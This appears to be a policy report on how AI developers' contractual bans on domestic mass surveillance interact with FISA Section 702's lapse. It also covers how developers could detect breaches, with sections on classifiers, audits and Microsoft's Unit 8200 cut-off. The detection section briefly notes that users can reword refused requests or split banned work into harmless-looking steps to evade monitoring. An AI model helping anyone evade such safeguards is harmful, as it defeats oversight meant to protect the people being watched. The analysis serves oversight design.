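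US surveillance law protects people based on both their legal status and their location. Section 702's targeting rules protect a foreign student in Ohio, but many of the rules for handling collected data protect only US persons. If the student wrote to a target, an FBI agent could search that data for the student's name without the special approval needed to search for the nurse's.

People who want to enter the country have even less protection. In 2024 Congress required that at least one agency's search procedures allow it to check all foreigners applying to travel to the United States against Section 702 data. PCLOB's staff reported in 2026 that the checks might not yet be meeting Congress's national security aims.

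OpenAI's March clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Adding "nationals" covers very few more people, mainly those born in American Samoa, who are US nationals but not citizens. The clause doesn't protect undocumented immigrants or people on student or work visas, even if they have lived in the country for decades.

Status is also hard to determine from the data. A phone's location history doesn't show whether its owner has a green card. The Pentagon's 2016 intelligence manual therefore presumes that anyone in the United States is a US person unless there is specific information to the contrary. A developer could copy that presumption, but an agency could then use a model to look for evidence that people were not US persons. A model that was better at finding such evidence would leave fewer people protected by the presumption.

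A location test is simpler and protects everyone who lives in the country, but the nurse would lose protection while visiting the cousin in Istanbul. A developer could fix this by protecting US persons everywhere as well as anyone in the United States, as Section 702's targeting rules did. A location test also protects foreign spies working in the country, so it would need an exception for counterintelligence, perhaps for people named in a FISA court order.

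Limits on which agencies can use a model are the easiest to check, because a developer knows who its customers are. But agencies work together and do similar things. Mulligan said OpenAI's contract excludes intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code. Title 10 governs the armed forces. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that legal scholars find the line between the two increasingly blurry, since work under either title can involve looking for patterns in data. According to Fortune, such a limit might not stop a Title 10 agency, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, from analysing bought data, but Laperruque reads OpenAI's exclusion as covering that agency. He also asks whether an excluded agency could use the model through a joint task force, or ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

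A contract with the Pentagon also can't control civilian agencies, though people who care about being watched may not care much which agency is doing it. Wittes acknowledges that his proposal wouldn't stop ICE from using Claude to find migrants, and says the solution is for Anthropic not to sell to ICE. A Pentagon contract wouldn't restrict the FBI or local police either, because they have their own contracts or buy AI tools from other companies.

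### What the Posse Comitatus clause restricts

OpenAI's contract also bars the Pentagon from using the company's system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The 1878 act makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Under this clause, a military unit generally couldn't use the model to help its soldiers search homes or arrest people for ordinary crimes.

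The clause leaves a lot of surveillance unrestricted. The act doesn't apply to the FBI, ICE, local police, or National Guard troops under a governor's command. Other laws let the military give civilian police information that it comes across during normal operations. Congress has also written exceptions, such as the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops at home in some emergencies. In the blog post *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, inrearkansas warns that a president could invoke the Insurrection Act to avoid the restrictions.

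The military can also watch people inside the US for reasons other than law enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military can use public information only if this is "tied to authorized national-security missions". That condition rules out ordinary policing but may not rule out much else. Laperruque gives as examples tracking movements through the stretches of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas", and assessing threats before a deployment to a US city. A commander could describe both as military missions.

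Because the clause permits whatever the act and other laws permit, it adds little to "all lawful purposes".

### What about everyone else in the world?

A ban on domestic surveillance doesn't protect most of the world's population. After someone posted Anthropic's statement on its dispute with the Pentagon to the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who isn't American asked whether the company thought "mass surveillance of non-Americans is just fine", and said liberal democracies should oppose mass surveillance in general. EFF had made a similar objection to Section 702 in an article that Common Dreams (2014) republished, arguing that human rights law obliges the United States to respect "the rights of all persons".

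The treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. PCLOB noted in 2014 that the US government interprets the treaty as not applying outside US territory, and that the countries that signed it had not settled how it applies to cross-border surveillance.

One reply is that a government has more power over people at home. It can arrest them, tax them and take away their children, and its leaders can use surveillance against journalists and opponents to stay in office. Amodei's objection that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values fits this argument. The argument gives a good reason to treat people at home differently from people abroad, but not to treat citizens differently from visa holders, whom the government can also deport. Foreigners abroad still have something to fear, since the United States can sanction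 them or kill them in a military strike.

A more practical reply is that foreign intelligence agencies exist to watch foreigners, so an agency might accept a ban on profiling Americans but would probably reject one that covered everybody. It could then buy a model from a supplier with no ban. Microsoft, however, says its ban on mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country, so a supplier can at least adopt a broader rule.

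Foreigners also have some legal protection. The government may collect their messages under Section 702 only for foreign intelligence purposes, and an analyst who used the programme to spy on a foreign acquaintance could go to prison. Executive Order 14086 lets people from countries designated by the Attorney General complain about US surveillance and have a special court review the outcome. But the government won't tell them whether it was watching them. It sends a standard reply saying that the review either found no violation or led to a decision requiring a remedy.

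Until now, foreigners have also benefited from the difficulty of sorting data. PCLOB found in 2014 that identifying and removing Americans' information from a large dataset took so much work that agencies typically handled the whole dataset under the stricter rules for US persons. A language model could make the sorting easy, and agencies would have less reason to extend those rules to foreigners.

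Machtiger argues that privacy rules for foreigners may protect Americans too. If an agency had to limit its use of the cousin's emails, for example, it would also be limiting its use of the nurse's replies.

### One profile, 500 or 5 million

Suppose a Pentagon office buys location records and has a model combine them with public posts to profile people living in the United States. Each profile describes where someone goes, whom they know and what they think about politics. The office has no court order and doesn't suspect any of these people of wrongdoing. It profiles one citizen, then 500, then 5 million, and then does the same for visa holders.

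| Candidate wording | 1 citizen | 500 citizens | 5 million citizens | Visa holders instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, but fewer laws apply |
| Law-anchored ban | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Permits |
| Listed-practices ban | Forbids, unless the contract makes an exception | Same | Same | Same |
| Function-based ban | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Same as for citizens |
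| Authorisation-based ban | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Same as for citizens |

Under the lawful-use standard, the number of people could still influence a judge. The Second Circuit worried about a "dragnet" in *Hasbajrami*, and a judge might apply that concern to 5 million profiles. Visa holders have a weaker case because the Privacy Act, which limits government files on people's political activity, protects only citizens and permanent residents.

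The function-based ban is the only one of the five whose result depends on the number of people. This fits the ordinary meaning of "mass", but the ban lets the office profile one person freely, and the office needs to know at what number between one and 500 it must stop.

The authorisation-based ban doesn't need to define "mass", because requiring a separate court order for each target limits the scale. At the 2025 rate of about 606 targets a year under FISA's probable-cause provisions, the government would need more than 8,000 years to target 5 million people.

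If the law-anchored ban included OpenAI's sentence on purchased data, it would probably forbid the office to profile even one citizen, but it would still let the office profile 5 million visa holders. Profiling the visa holders would also affect citizens, because location records aren't sorted by immigration status. The model would first have to go through everyone's records to work out who the visa holders were.

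## What happens to the ban when the law it cites is secret, changes or lapses?

OpenAI's contract requires the Pentagon to follow FISA when it handles private information in intelligence work. Part of FISA expired less than four months after OpenAI published that wording. Anyone applying the contract now has to decide whether "FISA" means the act as it stood in early 2026 or the act as it stands today.

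### Fixed and moving references

A contract can cite a law as it stood on a particular date (a fixed reference) or in whatever form it later takes (a moving reference). The choice matters only if the law changes, and either kind of reference could then protect people better.

Suppose the nurse from Ohio visits the cousin in Istanbul. The part of FISA that expired had also required the government to get a court order before targeting an American abroad for foreign intelligence. Without it, surveillance overseas is governed by Executive Order 12333, which requires the Attorney General to find probable cause but doesn't require a judge's approval. A contract tied to the law as it stood in early 2026 would still require the agency to get a court order, while one that follows the law as it changes would let the agency rely on the Attorney General's approval.

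Suppose Congress renews Section 702 and requires a warrant for US-person queries. A moving reference would include that requirement. Under a fixed reference, an agency that ran these queries without a warrant would break the law but not necessarily the contract, so the developer might have no right to suspend the service.

Agencies have a practical objection to fixed references, because their staff would have to follow both the current law and the law as it stood when the contract was signed, perhaps a different version for each supplier. They could also argue that a supplier shouldn't hold the government to law that Congress has since changed. That argument is weaker for rules the customer writes itself, because a contract that follows the latest version of those rules lets the customer loosen its own restrictions. A developer could ask for the law as it stood at signing plus any later change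 that adds protection, but agency staff would still have to track both the old law and the current one.

### Does OpenAI's contract fix the law?

In its published answers about the deal, OpenAI says the Pentagon must keep to current surveillance standards even if the government later changes them, because the contract "explicitly references" surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today".

The published wording doesn't support this. The phrases "all lawful purposes", "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" have no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" only identify the acts. If they fixed the version, the contract would refer to a FISA without Section 702, which Congress added thirty years later. Federal purchasing contracts routinely cite standard clauses by month and year, so the drafters had a familiar way to add a date.

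The published text gives a date for only one rule, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons from January 2023. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that even this date doesn't fix the 2023 version in place, because the contract describes the directive without making it a term of the agreement. If the Pentagon rewrites the directive, the range of "lawful purposes" changes with it.

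Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security work, said the company meant the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten replies that contract law doesn't usually work that way. Courts generally start with the contract's wording and give little weight to what one side privately intended unless the other side shared that intention. OpenAI would therefore need evidence that the Pentagon read the phrase the same way.

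OpenAI has two better arguments. The first is that the unpublished parts of the contract may contain a date. Lawfare points out that the public can't assess how the freeze works without the full agreement. The second is that the March sentence about "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" describes conduct instead of citing a statute, so a change to FISA wouldn't obviously alter it. The Pentagon could answer that the sentence only explains a limit that applies "consistent with applicable laws", whatever those laws are at the time.

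### How Section 702 lapsed

At the start of 2026, Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Republican defections in the House defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one, and Congress instead extended the law by ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. On 30 April both chambers agreed to an extension of about six weeks, which the House passed by 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026).

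President Trump made a longer deal harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily. Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed as a result. On 10 June, Senate Republicans blocked a five-week extension from Senator Ron Wyden that included new transparency requirements, according to his office (*Republicans Block Wyden Bill to Extend FISA for Five Weeks*, 2026). Two days later, all of FISA's Title VII, which contains Section 702, expired without a repeal vote because Congress had written the expiry date into the law.

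Little changed for the agencies at first. The Congressional Research Service explains that a transition clause keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date, and the FISA court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Providers must still comply with existing directives and remain protected from lawsuits over doing so. If a provider refuses, the FISA court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt. In 2008 the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary surveillance law that had expired.

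Unless Congress acts, collection under Section 702 must stop by 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose communications it could previously get under the section. If it applied for orders on all 349,823 targets from 2025, each of the court's eleven judges would get about 87 applications every day of the year. The agencies would drop most of these targets, many of whom wouldn't meet the probable-cause test. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a government figure that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on information from the programme. This figure doesn't show how much of the information the agencies could get in other ways, but the programme's supporters have good reason to think the loss would be large.

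To reduce that loss without a new statute, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 6 June. They urged him to have the agencies find other ways to watch the affected targets and, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

An executive order could tell the NSA to intercept more of the same foreigners' messages overseas, where FISA mostly doesn't apply, though it couldn't override the statute where it does apply. The nurse's emails to the cousin might then reach the agency without the FISA court approving any procedures for handling them. If the order was lawful, a contract that allowed any lawful use would let the model work on those emails as soon as the president signed the order.

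### The attempt to renew it this winter

Delays in confirming Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence held up renewal over the summer. Supporters now want to pass it before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds plans to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, explained the timing by saying that waiting until early 2027 would produce "a very different 702".

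In November the heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA wrote to Congress to urge renewal, warning that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. EFF's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (2026) objects to attaching the renewal to either the defence bill or a government funding bill. In a joint letter on 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote that adding the renewal without adequate debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them.

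The new Congress would have about ten weeks before collection has to stop, so the officials' warning isn't a strong reason to skip a separate debate in December. But Congress failed to agree on a renewal for much of 2026, so ten weeks might not be enough.

On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not yet settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treated the outcome as open. Congress could bring the section back unchanged, as one House bill proposes, or with a warrant requirement, as a Senate bill proposes. A contract with a moving reference to FISA could therefore refer to three versions of the act in about a year, first with Section 702, then without it, and then with a revised Section 702.

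A fixed reference would not fully avoid the problem. The text in force when OpenAI published its additions on 2 March included the expiry date of 20 April. The developer could argue that the contract fixed that date too, so Section 702 had ended for the contract's purposes. The Pentagon could argue that the contract preserved the section as it operated on the day of signing. A drafter who uses a fixed reference should therefore say whether it includes the expiry date.

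### Who can change the rules

OpenAI's February clause cites the Constitution, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. The agencies also follow procedures that the FISA court approves. The government can change some of these rules more easily than others.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | How quickly | Can a developer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as FISA | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually months or years, unless it contains an expiry date | Yes |
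| Court-approved procedures | The agencies, with the FISA court's approval | Usually at the yearly review | Often only later, with parts blacked out |
| Executive order, such as 12333 | The president | In a day | Usually |
| Pentagon directive or manual | The Pentagon, sometimes with the Attorney General's approval | When officials agree on a new text | Often, though some parts are secret |

A contract that follows the Pentagon's rules as they change can come to allow more without being amended. The department's 2016 intelligence manual, for example, gave agencies more time to decide which information about US persons to keep, and such a contract would have allowed the longer period too. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who found nothing in OpenAI's published terms to stop the Pentagon from changing its policies again.

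Officials can also change what a rule allows without rewriting it. Government lawyers may adopt a new reading of a statute in a classified memo, and a company that relies on the statute can end up bound by a reading it has never seen. Lawfare objects that OpenAI's approach "effectively shifts interpretation to the Pentagon". EFF says governments are willing to adopt "extreme and unfounded interpretations" of the law.

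Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, quotes a speech in which Senator Wyden described "another example of secret law related to Section 702" that directly affects Americans' privacy. Wyden said several administrations had refused to declassify it. He is the longest-serving member of either congressional intelligence committee, so he is in a good position to know. But he couldn't describe the matter in public, so outsiders can't judge whether it is as serious as he says.

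### The withheld court ruling

The FISA court's ruling of 17 March, which reportedly concerned tools for filtering search results, is a more concrete example. The heads of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Cotton and Mark Warner, asked the administration to release it by 15 May so senators could discuss it before voting on renewal. The administration didn't, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office.

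The law also sets a 180-day deadline for reviewing and publishing the ruling, and that deadline passed on 13 September. The duty falls on ODNI, as Baratta (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Starks (2026) reports in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* that Attorney General Todd Blanche had told lawmakers the administration would meet the deadline. On 26 October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Blanche and Clayton that the government was flagrantly violating the law on declassification. Warner's office said it expected Clayton to release the ruling. The government does not appear to have released it by early December, when EPIC's lawsuit for a copy was less than two weeks old.

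The government has a legitimate interest in keeping parts of the ruling secret, since details of its tools could help foreign targets avoid them. The Congressional Research Service noted in June that intelligence court opinions often appear several months late, with redactions, so the delay looked fairly normal at the time. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why the government missed the legal deadline, because it could have blacked out the sensitive passages.

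Even senators have had trouble finding out what the court decided. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) could say only that the ruling described serious abuses. Senators who wanted the findings had to read a separate classified letter at Senate Security, which handles the chamber's classified documents.

A developer has less access than a senator. OpenAI has staff with security clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to read every secret document. An engineer who did see the ruling couldn't discuss it with company lawyers who weren't cleared. EPIC calls the court's March order the only legal document that allows the programme to continue. A developer that allows all lawful uses of Section 702 data therefore depends on an order it can't read. If an analyst asks a model to find the nurse's messages among the cousin's, the developer can't look up whether the analyst first needed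 approval for a US-person query.

A defender of the lawful-use standard could reasonably argue that this job belongs to the FISA court and the Justice Department, which can read the ruling and have the power to make the agencies follow it. That arrangement leaves the developer with a ban it cannot enforce independently.

The ruling also complicates fixed references, because the court issued it 15 days after OpenAI published its March additions. Courts usually treat a ruling as explaining what a law already meant, so a contract that fixed the law as of 2 March should arguably include the ruling. But the Pentagon could argue that both sides meant the law as the government understood it at the time. If press reports about the ruling are correct, that reading would let the agencies keep their looser approach to filters.

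### Which companies can the government compel?

A law's intended use is sometimes secret even when its text is public. In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of an electronic communication service provider, the kind of company that must help with Section 702 collection. The new definition added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may do so. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

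The government wanted the new definition because the FISA court had ruled that the old one didn't cover a certain type of company. Officials kept that type classified but promised to apply the new definition only to such companies. Supporters could defend this as closing a narrow gap without telling foreign targets which services to avoid. Critics replied that the law's wording was much broader than the promise, and that a later administration could abandon the promise without changing the law.

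Warner tried to narrow the definition later that year. The Cato Institute reports that other senators worked privately to stop him, and that the final defence bill in December 2024 left the change out. The Senate bill that would add a warrant requirement would also narrow the definition. The 2024 wording expired with the rest of Title VII, but the transition clause keeps existing directives in force.

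An AI developer that stores its users' conversations could receive a directive itself. If the cousin used a chatbot to draft emails to the nurse, for example, the government could order the chatbot's developer to hand over those chats. The developer's ban on surveillance wouldn't help, because it restricts how customers use the model, and here the government would be compelling the company to provide data. The developer could challenge the directive in the FISA court, but it generally couldn't tell the cousin about it.

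### What the repeal did to each wording

The June repeal affects the five wordings differently, and for some of them the larger effect would come in March.

| Candidate wording | Effect since 12 June 2026 | Effect after 17 March 2027 if Congress doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | Almost none, because existing collection remains lawful | New collection that depended on Section 702 is no longer a permitted use |
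| Law-anchored ban | Unclear, because "FISA" could mean the act with or without Section 702 | The two readings differ more in practice |
| Listed-practices ban | None | None to the ban, but an exception for lawful intelligence work may cover less |
| Function-based ban | None | None |
| Authorisation-based ban | None | None to the wording, but disputes about an "equivalent" become more likely |

The lawful-use standard changes automatically with the law. It would become stricter in March if the programme ended, then looser again if Congress restored it. The standard is harder to apply to data that the agencies already hold. Suppose that in April 2027 an analyst asks a model to summarise emails that the NSA lawfully collected in 2026. The court's approval of the search procedures would have expired by then. The agency would argue that it could keep using the emails under the old restrictions,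 and the developer would have to find out whether that was right.

Under the law-anchored ban, the repeal slightly weakens the Pentagon's argument that incidental collection isn't "intentional" in Section 702's sense. If the ban follows the law as it changes, the Pentagon could no longer cite Section 702 once the last authorisation had expired. But FISA's older definition of electronic surveillance also refers to intentional targeting, so the Pentagon could still make a version of the argument.

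Anthropic's published ban on tracking people doesn't mention FISA, so the repeal doesn't change it. But if a customer's contract made an exception for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", the company's 2024 phrase, that exception would no longer cover messages that the government had no authority to collect. A new executive order could provide that authority and widen the exception again without Anthropic's agreement.

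The function-based ban avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the law. But it also stays the same when the law improves. If Congress required a judge to approve every search for an American, and a judge approved searches for 200 suspected members of a spy ring, the ban would still stop the agency from using the model to link their messages.

The authorisation-based ban would work well if the agency went back to individual FISA orders, but it wouldn't let the agency do much more than before. An order for the cousin's account would name the cousin, not the nurse, so the model still couldn't work on the nurse's emails. Disputes over the word "equivalent" would become more likely. If an executive order replaced some of the lost collection and had a senior official approve searches for named Americans, the agency could claim that this official's approval was equivalent to a judge's.

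## How can a developer detect and stop a breach?

Suppose an agency signs a contract that forbids it from using a developer's model to profile people in the United States, and one of its analysts does so anyway. The developer can enforce the ban only if it finds out. Whether it does depends on its safeguards and on whose computers the model runs on.

### What the developer can see

A developer can train a model to refuse some requests. The refusals work even on a computer the developer can't reach, unless the customer retrains the model. But the model can use only the conversation and any connected tools, so it usually can't check whether a court order that an analyst mentions exists. An analyst can also reword a refused request. Some developers relax refusals for government customers, though OpenAI says it won't give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models.

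A classifier is a separate program that scores each request or answer and can block it or alert a reviewer. The developer can update it without changing the model. OpenAI says running its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines, but its announcement includes no error rates.

Usage logs let the developer's staff review many requests and notice a pattern, such as one account asking about thousands of people. The logs record which account sent a request but not who wanted the work done, so they would do little to address Laperruque's concern that an excluded intelligence agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

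Staff with security clearances can ask an analyst what a project is for. OpenAI has promised to involve such staff but doesn't explain what they may inspect. If they saw a breach in classified work, the executives deciding whether to suspend the service might not be cleared to hear about it.

The customer can also have a senior official regularly sign a statement that it has kept to the ban. This takes little effort and makes the official answerable for the claim, but the official may know only what staff choose to report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this weakness in the FBI's checks on its assessments, a preliminary kind of inquiry. The FBI relied on staff to report their own breaches of the rules and acknowledged that this probably missed some (GAO, 2026).

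An outside auditor with the right clearances could detect more by comparing the developer's logs with the agency's files and court orders. The agency would have to agree to open those files, and the auditor would usually find a breach only after it happened.

Once the developer knows about a breach, it can suspend a user, a project or the whole contract. Suspension prevents further use of the model but doesn't delete the profiles the agency already has.

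### Where the model runs

The same safeguard can be strong on the developer's own servers and useless on the customer's.

| Arrangement | What the developer can inspect | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Requests, answers and account records, for as long as it keeps them | A request, an account or the whole service |
| Cloud service with zero data retention | Requests and answers while the model is working; afterwards, billing and similar records | The same, but with no archive to search for past breaches |
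| Classified cloud | Whatever the contract and its staff's clearances allow, which may be nothing | Depends on who operates the cloud |
| Customer's own machines | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Future updates and support |

Zero data retention is a promise not to store a customer's requests and answers once the model has responded. Customers have good reasons to want it, since a developer can't leak or hand over what it hasn't kept. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives. But if an agency profiles 20 people a day, each day's use will look harmless unless the developer keeps at least a running count.

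Developers report different levels of control over models deployed in a classified cloud. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety systems there. But Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, an Associated Press story published by Gulf News, describes the filing as an attempt to rebut the claim that the company is a supply-chain risk.

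Anthropic therefore had a reason to stress how little control it has. But if its account is accurate, it also couldn't detect mass surveillance of Americans on those networks. Its ban would depend on Claude's training, the Pentagon's good faith and whatever outsiders discovered.

### Why one request reveals little

The wording of a request may not show whether it breaches the ban. An agency that wants to identify protesters might ask a model to match a list of phone locations with a list of home addresses, and a health department tracing an outbreak might send almost the same request. "Translate this email" is even less informative, because the request is identical whether a foreign general or a nurse in Ohio wrote the email.

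An analyst can also split a banned project into steps that each look harmless, as Li did with the scientists' interviews. A reviewer who saw only one step would have little reason to object.

The requests don't show the purpose of the work or the source of the data, so someone has to record both before the work starts. A useful record would include the office, a description of the project, the source of the data, the authority under which it was obtained, and an estimate of how many people in the United States it covers. If the developer attached the record's number to every request, software could detect when a project registered as translating foreign officials' email began producing lists of Americans.

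An agency could lie in the record, but an auditor could check each specific entry, and a false entry would be easier to prove than a breach that depends on the meaning of "surveillance". For secret projects, the agency could keep the full record on its own network and give the developer only the number, if a cleared auditor could read the rest.

How much the developer needs to know also depends on the wording of the ban.

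| Candidate wording | Evidence needed to show a breach | Could usage logs be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | The legal basis for the work, any approvals, and the current law | Rarely |
| Law-anchored ban | The same, plus what the agency intended | Rarely, though a request sometimes reveals intent |
| Listed-practices ban | Tracking or profiling, a lack of consent, and the text of any exception | Partly |
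| Function-based ban | Answers about many identifiable people in the country | Often, if the logs link requests from the same project |
| Authorisation-based ban | Work on a person whom no order names | No, but an auditor could compare the names with the orders |

The function-based ban is the easiest for a developer to police without outside help, because most of the evidence is in the model's answers. Only someone who can see the court orders can easily check compliance with the authorisation-based ban.

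### Rare violations and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier mostly raises false alarms when violations are rare. In an example with invented numbers, an agency sends a model 1 million requests a day, of which 100 break the ban. The classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

| | Violations | Other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
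| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in 100 alerts is a real violation. If each alert took five minutes to review, the developer would need about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days, all with security clearances if the work was classified. Automatically blocking every flagged request instead would stop nearly 10,000 permitted requests a day. Pentagon officials complained about this kind of unpredictable blocking in their talks with Anthropic.

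A better classifier would help, but the improvement would have to be large. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one permitted request in 10,500.

Grouping the alerts by project is more promising. Suppose the million requests come from 500 projects that send 2,000 each, and all 100 violations come from one project. That project would produce about 114 alerts a day, compared with about 20 from each of the others, so reviewers would know where to look first. This wouldn't work if the agency spread its violations across many projects. Grouping could also lead reviewers to a lawful project whose requests look suspicious, such as one that traces the victims of foreign hackers.

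The assumption that the classifier catches 95% of violations is also generous. If a banned translation request has the same wording as a permitted one, a classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart.

### The FBI's audits as a model

The FBI has a much fuller system of checks for US-person queries. Each search requires a written reason and approval beforehand and two reviews afterwards. The law lets a supervisor approve a search, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in October 2025 that the FBI was accepting approval only from lawyers. The software will not run the search until the agent enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval. It then saves the search term, the date, the agent's identity and the written reason.

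Seven FBI auditors carry out one of the weekly reviews, and Justice Department lawyers carry out the other. According to ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, anyone involved in an improper query immediately loses access to raw FISA data while the FBI investigates.

A developer could copy several parts of this. It might be willing to suspend one analyst, for instance, because that is a much smaller step than cutting off an agency. The FBI's experience also suggests asking analysts to give reasons in their own words. Its software used to offer a drop-down list of common justifications, but in 2021 the FISA court questioned whether choosing one amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text that autumn.

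The reviews still depend on agents labelling their searches correctly. In 2021 the Justice Department found more than 60,000 queries with the wrong label, and in over 90% of these the agent had not marked an American's details as belonging to an American. Labelling has since improved. For years the checks missed the FBI's participants filter altogether, and Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* warns that other agencies or FBI systems may have similar tools that nobody has found. A developer that relied on customers to label their own sensitive projects would have the same problem.

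The system also handles very few searches by the standards of automated software. The Justice Department reviewed about 9,089 US-person queries in the year after the 2024 reforms, or roughly 25 a day. If the FBI's seven auditors checked the same number between them, each reviewed about 1,300 a year. If 1% of the million daily requests in the earlier example concerned Americans, the agency would need about 2,800 auditors working at that pace to read all of those requests.

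Checking a random sample would take less work but would miss rare violations. If reviewers picked 1,000 of the million requests each day, they would have about a 90% chance of missing all 100 violations. The Justice Department relied on samples for years, and went four years between reviews of some small FBI offices.

The FBI's batch searches offer a better way to scale up. Each one puts a whole list of search terms under one justification. The FBI ran 673 queries this way in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025, and PCLOB reports that only a few batch queries have broken the rules since September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve every batch. An agency could similarly approve an AI project once, with limits on its data, its purpose and the people it covers. Software would record each request and block any outside the limits, and people would review the project and the exceptions.

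One mistake in an approved project could still quickly cause many improper searches. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI queries that the Justice Department reviewed broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst's errors, the rate would have been 1.61%. An AI agent with the same misunderstanding could make more improper searches in an hour than the analyst made in six months, so the agency would need to catch the problem almost immediately. The FBI isn't close to doing this even for ordinary searches. ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring within a year.

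Unlike a developer, the FBI's reviewers can also read the case file and question the agent, and the FISA court can demand answers from the government. But Congress set the Justice Department's duty to audit every query to end no later than 20 April 2026, and it is unclear whether this spring's short extensions of Section 702 prolonged it. ODNI's *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* notes that the 2024 law doesn't require the FBI's own review of every query.

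### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is a rare public example of a technology company cutting off an intelligence agency for breaking the company's ban on mass surveillance of civilians.

In May 2025, after reports about the Israeli military's use of its products in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

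On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian had investigated with two Israeli-based outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Sources said officers could replay and analyse the calls of an entire population, and that the unit had a slogan, "A million calls an hour". A later Guardian story, republished by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a data centre in the Netherlands.

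Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They didn't open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't read their content in this kind of inquiry. The records showed how much storage in the Netherlands the ministry was using and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account.

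On 25 September, 50 days after the article appeared, Microsoft's president told staff that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) acknowledged that the Guardian's sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The company was also under pressure from employees and investors.

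Microsoft kept protecting Israel's computer networks, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says that the company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. That is reasonable if the ministry uses them for work other than the banned surveillance. But because translation looks the same in lawful and banned projects, Microsoft would have trouble knowing if the surveillance resumed on a smaller scale under another account.

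The cut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance either. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, cites Israeli military officials who said they had backed up the data beforehand and had lost no operational capability. Those officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but moving the data would have been an obvious precaution.

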